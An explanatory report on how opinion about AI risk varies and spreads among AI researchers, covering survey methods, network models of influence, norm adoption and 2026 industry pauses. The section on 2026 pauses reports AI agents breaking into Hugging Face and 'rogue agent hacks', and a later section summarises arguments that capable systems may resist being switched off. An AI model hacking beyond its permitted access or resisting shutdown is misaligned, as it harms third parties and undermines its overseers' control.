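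The survey results would be the same in both cases. Only the movers' opinions before they left would differ, with 60 of them worried in the first case and 45 in the second.

### Manski's reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski compared the difficulty of explaining why members of a group resemble each other to watching a person and their mirror image move at the same time. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the image caused the person's movements, the person caused the image's, or both responded to something else. Manski points out in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) that watching more people in front of more mirrors would not help.

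He called it the reflection problem, and Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, analyses when data on a group's behaviour can reveal whether the group influences its members. The simplest model, which Manski (1991) set out in the working paper, can be written for one measured characteristic as

*y* = *βm* + *γz* + *u*

Here *y* is a researcher's level of worry, measured in points above the university average, and *m* is the average worry in the researcher's group. *β* is the strength of the group's influence. In this example, *z* is 1 for people with access to unreleased models and 0 for everyone else, and *γ* is the direct effect of access. *u* is the effect of everything else on a person's worry and, by assumption, averages zero in every group.

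Suppose everyone at the company has access, nobody at the university does, and the company's average is 20 points higher. Averaging the equation over the company's staff gives *m* = *βm* + *γ*, or *m* = *γ*/(1 − *β*). Very different combinations fit:

| Influence of colleagues (*β*) | Direct effect of access (*γ*) | Company average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 20 |

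In the top row, colleagues have no influence. In the bottom row, access directly adds only 5 points, and colleagues raise the total to 20 by responding to each other's worry. Even a survey of a million people would not show which row is true.

The problem becomes solvable if access varies both within and between companies. Suppose 80% of staff at one company have access and 20% at another, and people with access are 10 points more worried than colleagues without it. If colleagues didn't influence each other, the companies' averages would differ by 6 points (0.6 × 10). With *β* = 0.5, they would differ by 12. This works only if the companies don't differ in anything else that affects worry. If the first company also gives its staff more stock, the extra 6 points could come from incentives.

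Researchers also need to know in advance which group influences a person's views, because Manski shows that data on behaviour alone can't reveal it. For Marta it could be her team, the whole company, her co-authors or the people she follows online. Manski thinks this limitation is why economists who see most social effects as illusions and sociologists who see them as fundamental have been able to disagree for so long.

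### When co-authors only seem to persuade each other

Co-authorship data are generally not enough to tell whether colleagues influence each other's views or similar people choose to work together, even though the data show whom each person works with and not just which group they belong to. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove this for observational social network data in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*.

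"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" opens with a question that parents ask: "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey's example inspires him, or because Joey has infected him with a parasite that suppresses fear. They may have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they met in a club for thrill-seekers. They may have met through a love of roller coasters, which comes from the same unrecorded taste for danger. Or the bridge may be collapsing, so that jumping is safer than staying. Restraining Joey would tend to keep Ian on the bridge only in the first two cases, where something passes from Joey to Ian.

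Colleagues' views are hardest to explain when the colleagues share a trait that no survey has measured. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 researchers, each has one regular co-author. Half of them have such a trait, perhaps a long-standing willingness to take speculative arguments seriously, and they write only with each other. At first nobody is worried about AI. Every year, 20% of the unworried researchers with the trait become worried on their own. Researchers without it never become worried, and nobody influences anyone else.

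After a year, 200 people are worried. The remaining 1,800 then go through the second year as follows:

| Co-author after the first year | People not yet worried | Became worried in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 160 | 32 (20%) |
| Not worried | 1,640 | 128 (8%) |

People with a worried co-author are two and a half times as likely to become worried themselves. Having a worried co-author is only a sign that a person has the trait that makes worry more likely. The pattern resembles persuasion because the co-author became worried first.

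So neither following people over time nor accounting for their earlier opinions solves the problem by itself. Shalizi and Thomas describe two general solutions: measuring everything in the hidden trait that affects opinions, or everything in it that affects who works with whom. One study they discuss matched users of a messaging service on 46 characteristics before estimating how far a new product spread between friends, but it could still have missed something. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) concludes that such complete measurement is generally impossible unless researchers control how the data are collected and can gather very detailed information about each person. Friends also tend to share surroundings, which can affect them both. For example, two co-authors at the same AI company might both change their views after watching an unreleased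 model improve.

The reverse mistake is just as relevant to comparisons of research areas. Shalizi and Thomas show that when opinions spread between similar people, a trait can predict an opinion without having any effect on it. Suppose an early sceptic of AI risk happens to be a roboticist and convinces several co-authors, who convince theirs. A later survey would find roboticists unusually sceptical because the first sceptic worked in robotics, but readers could easily conclude that working with clumsy machines makes people doubt that AI is dangerous.

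### Are the people closest to a technology less certain?

If colleagues agree because they share evidence, company researchers may have stronger views because they are closer to the technology. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that the relationship between closeness and confidence is less simple. In the usual version of the idea, uncertainty is high among the people who build a technology, because they know its weaknesses, low among people who use or manage it without having built it, and high again among outsiders who distrust it. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology.

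O'Donovan and colleagues cite this work and conclude from their survey that there is more uncertainty among the researchers closest to AI. However, they report no test comparing respondents by how close they are to AI. Their main evidence is the variety of worries that respondents named, but people can disagree without being uncertain. For example, half of a group could be sure that AI will escape human control while the other half is sure that it won't.

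One of their questions gives a rough measure of uncertainty. When asked what data companies should be allowed to use to train AI, 5% of the researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in another survey. This result doesn't refute the trough, which also predicts uncertainty among outsiders, but it doesn't support the claim about those who are closest.

The interviews seem to contradict that claim. Most of the current frontier company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more divided. If company researchers are the builders and academics are mostly users, the trough predicts the opposite. But someone can see a clear path and still be very unsure where it leads. One of these company researchers couldn't see what lay beyond the arrival of self-improving AI, and compared it to the event horizon of a black hole. Field and colleagues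 did not ask participants how sure they were of each answer, so their results can't settle the question.

It is also unclear who counts as close to a model. Lahsen studied scientists who build computer models of the climate and found it hard to separate producers from users, because many teams contribute to one model. Many teams also contribute to a frontier AI system, and someone who trains a model to follow instructions may know little about how another team chose its original data. Lahsen also found that modellers were sometimes less able than users to see their models' shortcomings. If that holds for AI, company researchers' confidence could come from their closeness to the models without being better founded.

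Confidence in a technology usually means trust that it will work, but many people worry about advanced AI because they expect it to work extremely well. A company researcher with no doubts about AI's abilities might fear it more than an academic who knows its faults. The trough therefore makes no clear prediction about who will be most concerned about AI risk. A survey could test its prediction about certainty by asking researchers for a range as well as a single estimate, such as the years between which they are 80% sure that AI will automate their own job, and comparing the widths of those ranges by how directly the researchers work on frontier models.

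Climate science also offers an example of experts agreeing partly for social reasons. *Sociology and Climate Change after Kyoto* (Yearley, 2009) describes a study of estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The range stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C for two decades, even though the science grew enormously. The study attributed this partly to how the research community worked, and noted that the range was wide enough for scientists to interpret it in different ways. AI researchers' median estimate for an extremely bad outcome also didn't change between 2016 and 2023, but they answered separately and didn't have to agree on a figure, so their habit of giving round numbers is a simpler explanation.

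### Joining opinions to the network

A linked study would survey the opinions of people in a co-authorship network, such as the one Roytburg and Miller built. It could start from the same sources, mainly DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language. The team would then need to match names to people, because treating two people called Wei Zhang as one creates a false bridge between their groups, and listing one person under two spellings can break a real bridge. Software can use affiliations and email addresses to tell people apart. It can also use their co-authors, but that assumes people stay within their usual circle, which is part of what the study is meant to find out. The team should therefore check a sample by hand, especially authors who seem to connect distant groups.

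A co-authorship tie is useful only if both co-authors answer the survey. If the response rate were 15%, as in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, and co-authors decided independently whether to reply, both would answer in only about 2% of ties (0.15²). At a 50% response rate, both would answer in 25%. It would be better to choose a few dozen groups of co-authors and follow up with everyone in them than to invite a small sample spread across the whole field.

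The questionnaire should ask separately about probability, priority and policy. It should also ask who respondents discuss AI risk with, because people who write a paper together about image compression may never have talked about it.

### Finding communities and measuring how much they differ

Before looking at any answers, the team would divide the network into communities, meaning groups whose members write mostly with each other. A common method looks for the division with the highest *modularity*:

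*Q* = Σ [*L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²]

The sum runs over all communities, and *m* is the number of ties in the network. For each community, *L* is the number of ties inside it and *d* is the sum of its members' co-author counts. The first term is the share of all ties that fall inside the community. The second is the share expected if everyone kept the same number of co-authors but chose them at random.

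In the six-person network from the first section, each trio (Ana, Ben and Chloe, or Dev, Emil and Fay) has three of the seven ties inside it, and its members' co-author counts add up to seven. Modularity is therefore 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or about 0.36. Moving Chloe into the other group lowers it to 0.12, and putting all six in one group gives 0. In a large network, many different divisions can have almost the same modularity, so the team should check whether its results hold under other divisions.

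The *intraclass correlation* then measures how much of the variation in opinion lies between communities:

intraclass correlation = between-community variance / (between-community variance + within-community variance)

Suppose respondents rate their concern from 0 to 1, and the variance is 0.02 between communities and 0.08 within them. The share of variation between communities is then 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, and the other four fifths is disagreement among members of the same community. Knowing someone's community would help a little in guessing their opinion.

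This figure can be too high when groups are small. If only five people in each community answer, chance adds 0.08/5, or 0.016, to the variance of the community averages. Failing to subtract that amount would nearly double the estimate of the real differences.

The intraclass correlation also makes ordinary survey results less precise, because answers from the same community partly duplicate each other. With 20 respondents in each of 50 communities and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 answers estimate the field's average about as precisely as 208 independent answers would, since 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 208.

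### Modelling the answers of individual co-authors

Communities have blurred edges, so the study should also compare individuals. A *network autocorrelation model* predicts each person's answer from the answers of their co-authors and from their own characteristics:

*yᵢ* = *ρ* Σ *wᵢⱼyⱼ* + *bxᵢ* + *eᵢ*

Researcher *i*'s answer is *yᵢ*, and co-author *j*'s is *yⱼ*. The weight *wᵢⱼ* measures how closely the two work together, and each person's weights add up to 1. *xᵢ* stands for characteristics such as employer, research area and career stage, *b* for their effects, and *eᵢ* for the variation left unexplained. The number of most interest is *ρ*, which is 0 if co-authors are no more alike than their characteristics would suggest.

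Suppose a researcher has written three papers with Ana and one with Dev, so Ana's view has a weight of 0.75 and Dev's has a weight of 0.25. If Ana gives catastrophe a 20% chance and Dev gives it 4%, their weighted average is 16%. With *ρ* = 0.3, this average adds 4.8 percentage points to the model's prediction for the researcher.

Ordinary regression would give the wrong *ρ* because the researcher's answer also appears in the equations for Ana and Dev, so software has to fit all the equations together. Even then, a positive *ρ* shows that co-authors' views resemble each other, but not that they persuaded each other. *ρ* would also be positive if co-authors chose each other for their views, or if they shared a source of evidence or an employer's stock plan that the model leaves out.

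### Correcting for communities that reply less

Response rates will differ between communities. Suppose two communities have 100 members each. In the first, 30 people reply and 18 of them are worried. In the second, ten reply and two are worried. Half of all respondents are worried, but this figure counts the first community three times as much as the second because more of its members replied. Weighting the two equally, since they are the same size, lowers the figure to 40%.

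Weighting assumes that the people who replied are typical of their community. Manski recommends starting with limits that assume nothing about non-respondents, like those in the second section. These limits run from 18% to 88% for the first community and from 2% to 92% for the second, so the answers alone don't show which community is more worried. Phoning a random sample of non-respondents would narrow these ranges more than any statistical correction.

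### Following people through job moves and new collaborations

A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, could show whether Marta's opinion changed before or after her move. Suppose 45% of a group of researchers are worried before they move to companies, and 60% are worried a year after moving. Among similar researchers who stay at universities, the share rises from 45% to 50% over the same period. The extra 10-point rise among those who moved can't be due to opinions they already had.

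A recruit's change of opinion after joining a frontier company might have begun before the move. People may apply to such a company because they have begun to take advanced AI seriously, and their opinions might have kept changing wherever they worked. A better comparison group would be people who accepted a job but have not started, or who narrowly missed getting one. To separate the effects of influence, evidence and incentives, the survey would also need to record each recruit's team, access to unreleased models and financial stake.

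New co-authorships allow a further check. Shalizi and Thomas describe an approach by Elwert and Christakis that compares people who could influence someone with people who are equally similar to that person but could not influence them. In a panel, Marta's future co-authors could serve as the second group. If her opinions are as close to theirs two years before they first work together as they are to her present co-authors' opinions, selection is probably the main cause. If she is much closer to her present co-authors, something about working together must matter. The check fails if she and her future co-authors have already been talking for years.

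The number of movers limits how precise the study can be. If 3% of 1,000 respondents left universities for frontier companies in a year, that would be only 30 people, and any percentage based on them would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The study should therefore recruit heavily among final-year PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, who are about to change jobs. Random assignment would provide even stronger evidence. A training programme that assigned fellows to offices or mentors by lottery could compare their opinions a year later without bias from who had chosen whom.

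### Why removing names would not protect respondents

Researchers usually protect survey respondents by deleting names before sharing the data, but this would hardly help in a linked study because the co-authorship network is public. In the six-person example, only Chloe and Dev have three co-authors, so anyone with the publication records could tell that a nameless respondent with three ties must be one of them. In a large network, many people have a unique pattern of co-authors, so someone could identify them by matching the anonymous network to the public one, and then see their answers.

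Averages can also expose people. If all five respondents in a small community say their company is hiding risks, the published average reveals what each of them said. The team could keep the linked data on a secure computer, let other researchers submit analyses to run there, and publish results only for groups above a minimum size. It could also add small random errors to the published figures. These measures make the results harder for others to check, but without them the employees with the most to lose would be the least likely to reply or to answer honestly.

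### Guessing opinions from papers and posts

A language model could estimate researchers' opinions from thousands of their papers and social media posts, including those of people who never answer surveys.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can greatly overstate how common a rare opinion is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 researchers hold a view, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of those who hold it and 90% of those who don't. It would flag 45 of the 50, but also 95 of the other 950. The estimate would then be 14% instead of 5%, and about two thirds of the researchers flagged would not hold the view.

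Inferring opinions from papers would also repeat the circularity in Roytburg and Miller's topic labels, because co-authors share a paper's text and would appear to agree even if they disagreed about AI risk. Each post has one author, but many researchers never post about AI risk, and those who do may write to suit an employer or an audience. Software can also misclassify a quotation or a joke as a belief.

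A study could limit these errors by asking some researchers for their opinions and, with their permission, comparing the answers with their writing. The team could then measure the software's error rate in each community and correct the totals. The team would still have no good reason to publish the software's estimate of any named person's views.

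## What does uneven opinion mean for changing professional norms?

A new norm can stall in a profession even when many people support it, or spread when few do, depending on how willingness to adopt it is distributed, whose behaviour people can see, and what they believe their colleagues think. Where practices in AI research have visibly changed, however, conference organisers or company executives made the decision. Researchers' opinions seem to have mattered mostly through the pressure they put on those people.

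### How many others have to go first

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied decisions that depend on how many other people have already made them. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter expects untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than tenured ones, because being one of a few strikers is riskier for them.

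His main example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one broken window. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

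In general, if *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, which means that everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined.

Now take 100 researchers and a possible norm, such as refusing to publish a paper without an assessment of how people could misuse the work. Thirty of them belong to a cluster with thresholds from 0 to 29. The other 70 will adopt the practice only after 40 people have. Adoption runs through the cluster and stops at 30. The table shows what happens if some of the outsiders become more willing:

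| Change among the 70 outsiders | Average threshold of all 100 | Final number of adopters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 30 |
| All 70 fall from 40 to 31 | 26.1 | 30 |
| Nine fall from 40 to 30 | 31.5 | 39 |
| Ten fall from 40 to 30 | 31.4 | 100 |

A change in ten people lowers the average by only one point but brings in everyone. A large shift among all the outsiders has no effect. A survey that reported average willingness would rank these cases in the wrong order.

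The surveys in the earlier sections don't measure thresholds, because respondents weren't asked how many colleagues would have to act before they did. Granovetter's model is also very sensitive to details. When he gave friends more influence than strangers in simulations of the 100-person riot, the most common result was a single rioter. Even without friendships, a random crowd of 100 from a city where 1% of people have a threshold of 0 would contain no one to start a riot 37% of the time. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why two similar research communities ended up with different norms than for predicting what either will do.

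### Why one contact may not be enough

The worked case assumes that all 100 researchers can see what the others do, but real researchers mostly see what their own colleagues and co-authors do. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguished things that spread through a single contact, such as disease or news, from behaviour that people copy only after several contacts have adopted it. They called the second kind complex contagion and expected costly, risky or controversial behaviour to spread this way.

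Suppose that in the six-person network from the first section, Ana, Ben and Chloe have adopted a norm, and everyone else needs to see two co-authors follow it before adopting it. Dev hears about the norm from Chloe, but she is his only co-author who follows it, so he doesn't adopt it, and neither do Emil and Fay. If Ben had also written a paper with Dev, and Chloe one with Emil, then Dev would adopt the norm, followed by Emil and then Fay. Bridge authors who connect safety and ethics research may likewise spread ideas between the two fields without spreading norms.

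Someone who wants to spread a practice that requires sacrifice may therefore do better to persuade five people in one laboratory than one person in each of five. The opposite would be true for a practice that people can try without sacrificing anything.

### Can a quarter of a profession change the rest?

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large a determined minority has to be to overturn a convention. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, members met in pairs and tried to choose the same name for a picture of a face, earning money if they matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who had been told to use a rival name in every round. Minorities smaller than about 25% failed to change the convention, but at about 25% most of the group switched. In one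 case, a single extra person made the difference.

The minority in the experiment persistently behaved differently, while the 38% of respondents in the 2023 survey who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance only answered a question. The experiment's participants also had no reason to care which name the group adopted, and they lost money when they failed to match. A researcher who refuses to work on a project may lose a job, and colleagues who continue the work may gain one.

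Clustering weakens the comparison further, because the experiment paired people at random. Suppose 250 of 1,000 researchers are committed to a norm, everyone has the same number of working contacts, and 80% of the committed researchers' contacts are with each other. Committed researchers would then make up only about 7% of the other researchers' contacts (0.2 × 250/750). The 25% figure comes from one game, and nobody has shown that it applies to a profession.

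### What researchers think their colleagues think

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when people misjudge what their peers privately believe, often because everyone keeps quiet for the same reason. The 2025 interviews suggested that many academics keep quiet about an intelligence explosion for fear of ridicule. If so, each of them sees colleagues who appear sceptical, and people who would act if enough colleagues agreed with them don't act, even when enough do.

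Michael and colleagues looked for such mistakes in their 2022 survey of language researchers. Besides giving their own opinions, respondents predicted what share of the field's active researchers would agree with each statement:

| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems of current systems | 47% | 25% |
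| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Releasing a system that is easy to misuse is unethical | 57% | 59% |

The first and third rows may show pluralistic ignorance, or only that respondents were unsure what their colleagues thought. Only 11% of respondents foresaw that more than 80% would want more work across disciplines, but people who had no idea and guessed 50% every time would have produced almost the same averages. Their guesses would also have been accurate on evenly divided questions. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain people may give answers nearer the middle. Respondents were also predicting the views of the whole field, while the team could check those predictions only against the 5% who replied.

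The average predictions were fairly accurate on the subjects closest to AI risk. Respondents knew that the field was divided over whether AGI should be a priority. They were also right on average about government regulation, which 41% supported, but many individual predictions were far off. For example, 31% of respondents predicted that no more than 20% would support regulation. Any of them who supported it themselves may have felt much more alone than they were. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error.

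A public statement can correct such mistakes by showing people how many others agree. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed "Pacing the Frontier" partly because he thought it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

### A norm by decree at NeurIPS

In 2020 the NeurIPS organisers required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms to society as well as benefits, rather than waiting for the practice to spread from one researcher to the next. They made it easy to comply by barring reviewers from rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, and by letting researchers write that they foresaw no consequences for society from theoretical work.

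*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of the statements. Their writers discussed subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but differed in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that a requirement to write them needs the right incentives, clear guidance and open discussion.

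In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, whose questions include whether authors have discussed possible negative effects on society. Rules can therefore change what nearly everyone writes within a year, and can change it back. These changes don't show whether researchers came to expect this kind of reflection from each other. A better test would be how many authors kept writing full statements once only the checklist was required.

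### Google, Microsoft and the Pentagon

In 2018 Google employees protested Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI. Conger (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* that nearly 4,000 had signed a petition and about a dozen were resigning. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

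Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so fewer than 5% had signed. The petition still worked, probably because executives feared losing staff who were hard to replace. Microsoft employees also objected that autumn to their company's bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract, but Microsoft said it would go on supplying the military.

Google's promise about weapons did not last either, and the company removed it from its principles in February 2025. The protest had changed a decision but did not create a norm strong enough to bind later executives.

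### A pledge to stop together

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes a pledge meant to remove the danger of going first. Researchers at frontier companies would promise to stop work on advancing AI for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of each company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would keep their names secret until enough people had signed, but would show how many had signed at each company without naming the companies. The proposal was inspired by a moratorium in biology, where researchers agreed to halt their own work on "mirror life" because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

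The threshold model shows why this could work. Suppose the 100 researchers from the worked case all have the same employer and are deciding whether to stop work. If they act one after another, only 30 stop. If they sign a pledge that takes effect at 41 signatures, all 100 can safely sign, because nobody will have to stop with fewer than 40 others. If the pledge took effect at only 30 signatures, the other 70 couldn't be sure that enough people would stop with them, so only the original 30 would sign and stop.

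However, requiring *N* people at *every* company lets the least willing workforce block everyone else. The proposal's example of a public count shows 27, 98 and 125 signatures at three companies. If *N* were 50, nobody would stop, even though 250 people had signed. The proposal lists seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, the chance of all seven reaching it would be only about 21%.

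Signers would also face risks that a petition doesn't carry. They could lose their jobs, and those on US work visas such as the H-1B would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might attract government attention. The organisers would have to verify where people work without alerting employers, and according to the proposal there is probably no risk-free way to do this. Nothing would force signers to keep their word once the pledge took effect, so some could free ride, which Macy and Evtushenko list among the obstacles to collective action. One reader doubted that a walkout would achieve much if progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers.

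Nobody has launched the pledge, and its author could not lead it. The proposed first step is a survey of what employees would be willing to sign. The survey would be useful even if no pledge followed, because it would come close to measuring thresholds.

### Who decided to slow down in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused some for several weeks after two incidents of its own, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Some people in the industry credited the employees' statement for the pauses. A commentator who posts as Roon asked whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story". But the incidents had also prompted the statement, so the pauses might have happened without it.

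The clearest test so far is Anthropic's decision to delay its next model, which followed no new incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it needed the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to subjects such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves later ones.

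Estimates of the delay's importance differ widely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks while its other research continues. The group expects more from the waiting period, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more research.

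Amodei gives little credit to a change in researchers' opinion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he says that AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him to slow down. Executives have reasons to present their decisions as responses to evidence rather than pressure, so his account doesn't settle whether researchers' opinion influenced him. He had signed the employees' statement and also took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from it. When Anthropic announced its summer pause, it mentioned the letter and promised to say more about how the company would contribute.

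Opinion can also reach executives through hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would let a small number of sought-after researchers change a rival's behaviour without persuading their colleagues. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't care about, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

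### The case that incentives and law matter more

Even if researchers all agreed about the danger, they might be unable to slow a race between companies. Suppose each of five companies would slow down only if the other four did. None would move first, although all five would prefer a slower pace. In Granovetter's terms, competition has given every company the highest possible threshold, and changing employees' minds would not lower it. A law that applied to all five would remove the problem, because no company would have to trust the others to slow down.

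Companies have described their situation in similar terms. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a way to slow or pause AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The plan would depend on the other leading companies taking part and on credible evidence that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa didn't believe it was a genuine call to slow down. Amodei later wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

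Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that technology develops where there is money to be made, and that regulation matters because it changes which uses are profitable. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for restraint. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

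A national law would still leave competition between countries. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause". Lifland instead concludes from the same rivalry that making the risk very small will probably require an international agreement.

Researchers' opinions still matter, because legislators consult experts and cite their petitions. Opinion may also affect how well a law works. Researchers complied with the NeurIPS statement requirement in very different ways, and a legal duty to assess risks could likewise produce anything from a careful study to a few vague sentences. Amodei wants the law to place outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. These evaluators could check the quality of an assessment, regardless of how many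 of the company's researchers believed in it.

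## What does uneven opinion mean for building up research on AI risk?

People who want more research on AI risk can use data on how opinion varies across the field to decide whom to talk to and what to discuss. The data are a poor guide to how many researchers would join them, because researchers who worry about AI aren't necessarily willing to work on its risks. Their willingness depends heavily on whether they can find a problem that suits their skills.

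### Interviews with 97 researchers in 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through informal recommendations. Each interview covered the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

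*Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that participants were split on both arguments. Some who disagreed expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work or catch it in testing. Seventeen participants said they worried more about people misusing AI. Opinions about timing were not very firm. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AI would never reach human level, nine went on to estimate when it might.

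Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to interest researchers in AI risk, but "a lasting effect" could include becoming more sceptical. People may also have exaggerated the effect to be polite to Gates, and there was no comparison group of researchers who weren't interviewed. Taken at face value, the figures imply four to seven hours of conversation for each person who did something new, and the new activity might have been as small as reading a paper.

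Only 13 of the 55 people (24%) who answered a question about working on AI alignment were potentially interested. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so the share among all participants is probably lower. It would be 13% if no other participant was interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or some incentive. Some others said they were not interested because they had different skills and priorities, or because they would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

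The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, so their figures on what researchers believed are out of date, but the request for specific problems still shapes recruitment. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presents open problems and advises readers to choose one "whose language already feels like home".

### What researchers liked to read

Gates also ran a pilot study with Collin Burns, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022). They showed 28 authors from major machine learning conferences several introductions to AI safety and asked how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was. A series of blog posts by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ranked highest. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith ranked lowest, although they were popular in effective altruism, a movement that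 tries to work out how to do the most good. Respondents wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical or speculative approaches.

Readers of the study pointed out that people can like a text without being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers may have liked them because there was little to dispute. But a talk by Gates that was about alignment and existential risk throughout was among the next most popular items, so the subject alone didn't put people off. Another reader suspected that the author's status mattered and suggested showing the same texts under different authors' names, which would be a good test.

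One reader objected to choosing arguments for how well they persuade, because a false argument can persuade people too. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates raises a related worry, warning young effective altruists against seeing researchers as "a crowd of young, influenceable proto-EAs".

### An hour at Harvard

At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

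Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks down the changes by how much people said they already knew about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
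| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views seem to have changed most, but people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who was persuaded by the talk might have concluded afterward that they had known little before it. The expert row is based on two people.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting through a talk and then answering the same question again. Some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they left because they were unconvinced, the measured average rise is too large. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study themselves.

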